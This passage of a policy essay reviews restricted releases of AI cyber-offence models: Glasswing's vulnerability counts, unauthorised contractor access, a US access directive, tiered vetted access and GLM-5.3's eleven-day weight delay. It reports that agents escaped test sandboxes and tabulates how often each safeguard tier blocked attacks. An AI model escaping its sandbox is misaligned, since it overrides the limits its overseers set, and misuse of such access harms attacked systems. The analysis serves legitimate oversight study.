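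*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which predates these programmes, suggests that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access during a staged release. Participants would then have less reason to fear losing their place if they published unflattering results. But a board would be slower, and a few weeks' delay matters when the advantage may last only a few months.

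### Many flaws found, few known fixes

Partners found flaws much faster than before. The programme uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

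Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated serious. Outside security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Progress after that was slow. The May figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and from its update. The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

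| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as duplicates | not given | 2 | 1,670 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers have fixed more than the 0.6% of flaws that Anthropic lists as fixed (217 of 37,966), because some fixes never reach its list. Anthropic had also not yet told maintainers about most of the flaws. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and has been sceptical of the project from the start, has traced 442 official vulnerability records to Anthropic. That is twice the number of listed fixes, and developers usually publish such a record together with a patch. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else reported and a maintainer has since fixed.

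Even so, 15 more listed fixes in eight weeks is very few. Some findings didn't need a fix. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six low in severity. Curl is one project, and its reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, but results like these give volunteers a good reason to put the next batch aside.

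In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take Anthropic's account on trust. The company had a reasonable answer then, because the software industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November that answer was much weaker, because the 90 days had long passed for every flaw reported in the spring.

The total for the partners' own software is more impressive but less informative. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd cites a survey in which some of the partners reported 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many they had patched. Large companies probably fixed a much higher share than volunteers did, since they control their own code and can assign staff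 to it, but the survey data are too incomplete to confirm this.

Defenders were often held back by the time it took to repair flaws rather than by lack of access to the model. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In the three weeks before the May update, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. They were repairing their own code and needed nobody else's approval. Anthropic has since put money into the repair work through a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

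The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. In June, it thought many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Twelve weeks later, GLM-5.3, which builds exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview, was available for download. That was 20 weeks after Glasswing began, fairly close to the 24 weeks that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' game. But the defender in that game could use the whole period to patch and distribute, while many real maintainers spent it waiting for reports or working through them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted in April that restricting the model would give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage but not restore lasting control.

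### Uninvited users

People Anthropic had not selected also used Mythos Preview. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using it since the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location from previously leaked information about the company's practices. The group had apparently not used it for cyberattacks.

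Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no sign that its core systems were affected. Anthropic has since confirmed that a few contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks through an API key they should not have had. The two accounts may describe the same incident.

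Vetting the partners did not prevent this, because the intruders came in through a supplier. But the consequences were much milder than those of the LLaMA leak. The intruders could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end their access once it knew about the intrusion.

### The June directive

In June 2026 the US government used the power to revoke access on a much larger scale. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for selected organisations. Days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Ten days before that directive, an executive order had set up a voluntary programme for the government to test developers' advanced models for up to a month before release.

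Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. It probably didn't try to separate users by nationality because an ordinary account doesn't show nationality, and a company in Ohio may have engineers from a dozen countries. Anthropic did not think the government's concern about a possible security issue justified the order.

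The revocation worked in that every customer lost both models, which no government could have achieved with weights people had already downloaded. It also cut off American customers whom the directive was not meant to affect. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported on 27 June that selected organisations were getting Mythos back. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about three weeks.

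More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones. This is a strong argument that foreign attackers could manage without Mythos. It also weakens the letter's other claim, that the order deprived defenders of their best tools, because defenders could switch to the same substitutes. The order probably hurt attackers and lawful users a little, and lawful users more, because they had built the models into their work, while attackers had mostly never had approved access to Mythos.

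The government had some reason to worry. A US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, and Senator Mark Warner said that it had broken into almost all of them within hours. But the people responsible for fixing such vulnerabilities need a model that can find them.

A revocable release also burdens customers even if nobody revokes it. After June, a bank or software company that relied on Fable had to plan for losing it overnight and pay for an alternative, while a customer running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware did not have to.

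### One model in two versions

Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, a stricter one for most customers and a looser one for organisations that pass a check. OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme for its cyber models on the same principle. A provider that knows who is asking can treat identical requests differently, for example by helping a hospital's security team with a request it would refuse from an unknown user.

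In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program and divided vetted access into three tiers. Todd reports these conditions, along with Anthropic's tests of how often each version blocked attempts at attacks with several stages:

| Version | Who can have it | Stated wait | Trials blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | None | All, at the first prompt |
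| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | A few weeks | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Not given; the US government takes part in the review | Not given |

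These tiers are fairer than Glasswing's original list. A municipal water company or a volunteer maintainer can now apply without being important to 100 million people, though they had to wait six months for the chance. A researcher with no record of reported flaws is still likely to be refused, and applicants need a paid plan or an account with billing, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

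In the tests, the model on Red Team Access completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions on this tier as they happen, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, safety depends on admitting the right organisations and noticing misuse. Anthropic's September report described attackers who used stolen API keys for weeks. A key stolen from a company on this tier would be far more valuable to them than an ordinary one.

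When the tiers launched, every enrolled organisation had to let Anthropic retain its data for monitoring, which would help detect a stolen key. Anthropic also planned to offer these customers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer investigates alerts. Anthropic would therefore know less about the users whose requests it blocks least.

Vetting users also doesn't protect against misbehavior by the model itself. An honest company can test Mythos on a copy of its network, and the model may break out of the test environment, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in July. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version escaped less often in Anthropic's controlled tests. That is an improvement, but vetting users can't prevent the remaining escapes.

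### Eleven days for GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 fell between these programmes and an immediate download. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave vetted security partners time to test it. According to the Italian company noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

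Eleven days is long enough for testers to run the standard hacking benchmarks and try the usual jailbreaks, and for a cloud company to scan its most exposed systems and patch whatever it controls. The announcement also gave other defenders some warning. But eleven days is too short for most repairs. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview, and in Landolt and colleagues' game the patch then took about nine weeks to reach every user.

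At illustrative rates that give a one-year head start about a 70% chance of success, Commey's formula gives an eleven-day head start (τ = 11/365) a 7% chance. Those rates are guesses, but defenders would have to be implausibly fast for eleven days to make much difference.

The delay also covered only the weights. Before their release, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API and coding subscriptions, where Z.ai could monitor them. The delay therefore held back abusers who needed privacy or wanted to remove the model's refusals, but not those who could disguise an attack as ordinary security work.

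A testing period protects people only if a bad result can change the decision. In August 2019, OpenAI said it might change its plans for the full GPT-2 in response to misuse of the latest version or its partners' findings. Z.ai named a release date when it announced its model, then published the weights early. It may have been willing to stop if its partners had found something alarming, but according to noze's description, the material released with the weights explained the licence and benchmark methods but not what the partners had found or fixed.

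After 25 August, it was too late to reconsider the release. By 2 September, people had downloaded one third-party compressed version 74,544 times, as well as copies from Z.ai.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Time gained | Known repairs | Leakage | Who was admitted early | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Under nine months | None, but research on detection and bias | No known leak; others built copies | Four research partners | No |
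| LLaMA | About a week | None | Weights | Researchers approved by Meta | No |
| Mythos Preview | 20 weeks until GLM-5.3's weights | 271 in Firefox, 217 listed for open-source projects, partners' total unknown | Unauthorised use, but no known loss of weights | About 50 organisations, later 200 | Yes |
| June directive | No delay to attackers shown | None | Not applicable | Selected organisations regained Mythos first | Yes, within about three weeks |
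| Two versions | Continuing | Unknown | Possible through stolen keys | Applicants in three tiers | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 days | None published with the weights | No known leak before publication | Security partners chosen by Z.ai | No |

Keeping the weights made the largest difference. It let Anthropic correct at least one serious mistake with Mythos Preview, while Meta could not undo its first mistake with LLaMA.

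The length of a delay is a poor measure of its usefulness. GPT-2's delay was by far the longest before a planned public download, but nobody could use the time to install a defence. Mythos Preview's delay was shorter but more useful because software can be repaired. It would have been more useful still if Anthropic had arranged money and staff for maintainers before sending them thousands of reports. A developer planning a head start should probably base its length on how long the repairs will take.

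### Is vetting worth it?

The best reason to vet users is that banned abusers are otherwise hard to keep out. An organisation that loses vetted access can't just open another account, because it would need a new identity, a new record of legitimate work and another review. Vetted users therefore have much more to lose from breaking the rules. Vetting also lets a provider keep strict safeguards for the general public without blocking defenders, as happened to Hugging Face when American models refused to help it investigate a breach.

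Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. If the provider admits 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers, it lets in 7,920 honest users and 10 attackers. Attackers then make up about one in 800 users, compared with one in 100 applicants.

By the same numbers, the provider has refused 1,980 honest people in order to stop 90 attackers. Those people are unlikely to be a random selection, because it is far easier for Microsoft to prove that it does security work than for a self-taught researcher in Nairobi or a clinic with one technician. People who already have little protection may therefore get the tools last, while a skilled criminal among the 90 can run GLM-5.3 privately for a couple of days for about $2,500. The honest applicants can use GLM-5.3 too, but if everyone the provider refuses does so, including the attackers,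 vetting has protected nobody.

The case for vetting users, like the case for withholding weights, therefore weakens as open models catch up with closed ones. A provider that never relaxes its checks will eventually deny honest people capabilities that attackers can get by downloading an open model. The provider may be slow to notice this because it can also sell exclusive access.

Governments have their own interest in who gets access. The June directive sorted people by nationality, although a German maintainer's patch protects American computers as well as a Californian's does. Now that the US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, a foreign power company may reasonably ask whether its application depends on its security work or on its country's relations with the United States.

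Providers could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many applicants they refuse, broken down by country and size of organisation, with their reasons and the results of appeals. They could also say in advance when each capability will move to a less restricted tier, either on a set date or once a condition is met, such as the release of an open-weight model that matches it.
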